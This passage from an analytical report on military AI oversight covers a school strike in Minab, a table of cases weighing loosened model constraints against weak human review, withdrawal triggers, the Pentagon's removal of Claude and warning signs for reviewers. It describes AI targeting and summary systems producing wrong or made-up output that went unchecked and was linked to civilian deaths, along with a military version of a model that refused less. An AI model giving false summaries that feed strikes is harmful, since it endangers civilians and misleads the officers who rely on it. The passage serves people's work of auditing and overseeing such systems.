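Congress had created a Pentagon office to prevent strikes like this one. Hegseth had "dramatically scaled back" the office before the war, according to Michigan Public, and officials involved in the investigation considered the cuts in civilian-protection staff one of the causes of the strike. The inspector general's findings in May about the wider programme are consistent with that view.

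A full staff might still have trusted the same database and failed to save the school. But their job was to look for signs of civilians near a target, and someone with a recent satellite image and a search engine would have had a good chance of finding those signs in Minab within half an hour.

Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to check intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul*. Palantir has built tools that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. Such a tool could well have caught this mistake if it could read the analyst's note. But staff may trust the new tool as they trusted Maven and skip their own checks.

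### Which cases involved a loosened constraint

| Case | Loosened constraint | Weak oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot, 2003 | None | Yes: poor communications, and crews trained to trust the software |
| Lavender | Yes, if the officers are right: the army relaxed its own rules on targets and civilian deaths | Yes, if the officers are right: 20 seconds a name |
| Claude in Venezuela | Probably, because the Department's version refused less and had a looser usage policy | Not known |
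| School in Minab | Probably in the Claude models inside Maven, but no public finding links this to the strike | Yes: an outdated record, a lost note and fewer staff to check |

None of these deaths is known to have resulted from removing a model's refusals. This is weak evidence that removing them is safe, because the logs of the recent operations are secret, but much better evidence that a system can kill the wrong people with its constraints intact. An approver who studies only the change to the model may therefore miss the larger danger that nobody checks the model's output.

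### Deciding in advance when to stop

Officials should agree on what would trigger a system's withdrawal before anyone uses it, because it is hard to withdraw a system in the middle of an operation, when staff depend on it and the commander is busy. For the analyst's model, the triggers could be a death linked to a false summary, a failure rate above the one the approver accepted, an unexplained change in the model's answers, or a gap in the logs. Losing the people who check the summaries should also be a trigger, because the approval assumed they would be there.

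A unit can respond to a fault without withdrawing the system completely. If the model's summaries include made-up addresses, the unit can stop using them for strikes but continue using them for background reports. If the fault began with an update, the unit can return to the previous version. Any analyst should be able to pause the model for her own task, but restarting it after a serious fault should require approval from a senior official outside the unit.

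The unit also needs another way to do the work if the model is withdrawn. If analysts summarise 100 transcripts a day by hand and each takes 20 minutes, the work takes about 33 hours, or a full day for a little over four people. A headquarters that cut those four posts when it adopted the model can't return to the old method. Switching to a second supplier's model is quicker, but that model needs the same tests as the first, and the analysts need practice with it.

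### The order to remove Claude

The Department's removal of Claude is the best-documented withdrawal so far. It resulted from the contract dispute, not a malfunction, so during a war the Department had to replace a system that its staff liked.

The deadline for removing Anthropic's technology from Pentagon systems moved twice. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* describes the first detailed order, from the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies. It covered systems for nuclear weapons and missile defence, among others. Only Davies could grant exemptions, and only for critical work with a plan for managing the risk and no viable alternative. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) reports that she reissued the memo in April with a new 180-day deadline.

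| Date in 2026 | Event | Resulting deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | Hegseth allows six months | 27 August |
| 6 March | Davies orders removal within 180 days | 2 September |
| 2 April | Davies reissues the order | 29 September |
| 21 May | The Air Force issues its own order | |
| 9 July | The Air Force Research Laboratory formally notifies contractors | 1 September for those contractors |

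The laboratory sent its notice 98 days into the 180-day period, although some contractors seem to have heard earlier. Contractors then had to find where they were using Claude before they could remove it. Software companies build on each other's products, so a contractor may not know that a program it bought sends requests to Claude. An inventory made when the Department first adopted the model would have saved much of this work.

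In Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), a Reuters article, people who work with the military said that some users were also resisting by delaying the switch, while others expected the dispute to pass. Some had gone back to searching data by hand in Microsoft Excel. Maven used many prompts and workflows that developers had built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The chief executive of one contractor estimated that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months.

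The Department hadn't prepared a replacement. It didn't begin formally testing rival models, with 25 "power users", until three days after Hegseth declared Anthropic a risk, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Anthropic had offered to keep its models available for as long as the Department needed them, which a bankrupt supplier couldn't have done.

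The Department missed the August date. Michael said in Vincent's report that about a tenth of the classified work still ran on Claude by 10 September, although Maven had switched "months ago". On 5 October the Department announced that it "has ceased the use of Anthropic products". But according to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, several people told the BBC that staff had still been using Claude the week before, when the final deadline fell, including in operations against Iran. Lauren Kahn of Georgetown University, a former defence official, said the delay showed that such tools "are not just plug and play".

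Later statements don't quite settle whether the removal is complete. *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* (Belfiore, 2026) reports that in October Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the Pentagon no longer used Anthropic's models and the change hadn't disrupted operations. Sankar has a commercial reason to say so, since his company had to make the switch. When an interviewer asked Michael in November whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, he answered "Not for sort of war activities," and said it wasn't being used for the things Anthropic refuses to do either (Freedom Bunker, *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). His answer is narrower than the October announcement and could leave room for some other use.

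The Department took about seven months, much less than the contractor's estimate of 12 to 18. Either the estimate was too high or the Department shortened its checks, and outsiders can't tell which. The difference matters because tests of a workflow with one model don't establish how it will behave with another. For example, a prompt that made Claude admit uncertainty may not do the same with ChatGPT or Grok.

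### Warning signs for a reviewer

A reviewer with access to the logs and the staff can look for these signs:

- *Approvals get faster as the number of targets rises.* Reviewers should compare the time spent on each item with the time needed to open the source material.
- *Nobody ever says no.* If officers have accepted the last 1,000 recommendations, practice orders can show whether they are really checking.
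- *Corrections go somewhere the system doesn't read.* The reviewer can pick ten known errors and check whether each one has reached the database that the model uses.
- *The error rate is old.* Somebody measured it before the last update, or before a commander lowered a threshold.
- *Each side thinks the other is checking.* Staff expect the software to catch bad data, while the supplier's contract says that data is the customer's responsibility.
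- *Operators can't say which mode the system is in*, or what it will do if they do nothing.
- *The checkers have left.* Their posts still appear in the approval document, but they are empty or their holders have other jobs.
- *The logs have gaps, or nobody has opened them.* A record of who reads the logs will show this.
- *Nobody has a complete list of where the model runs.* The unit couldn't withdraw it quickly even if it wanted to.
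- *The fallback exists only on paper.* The reviewer can ask when staff last worked for a day without the model, and how many summaries they finished.
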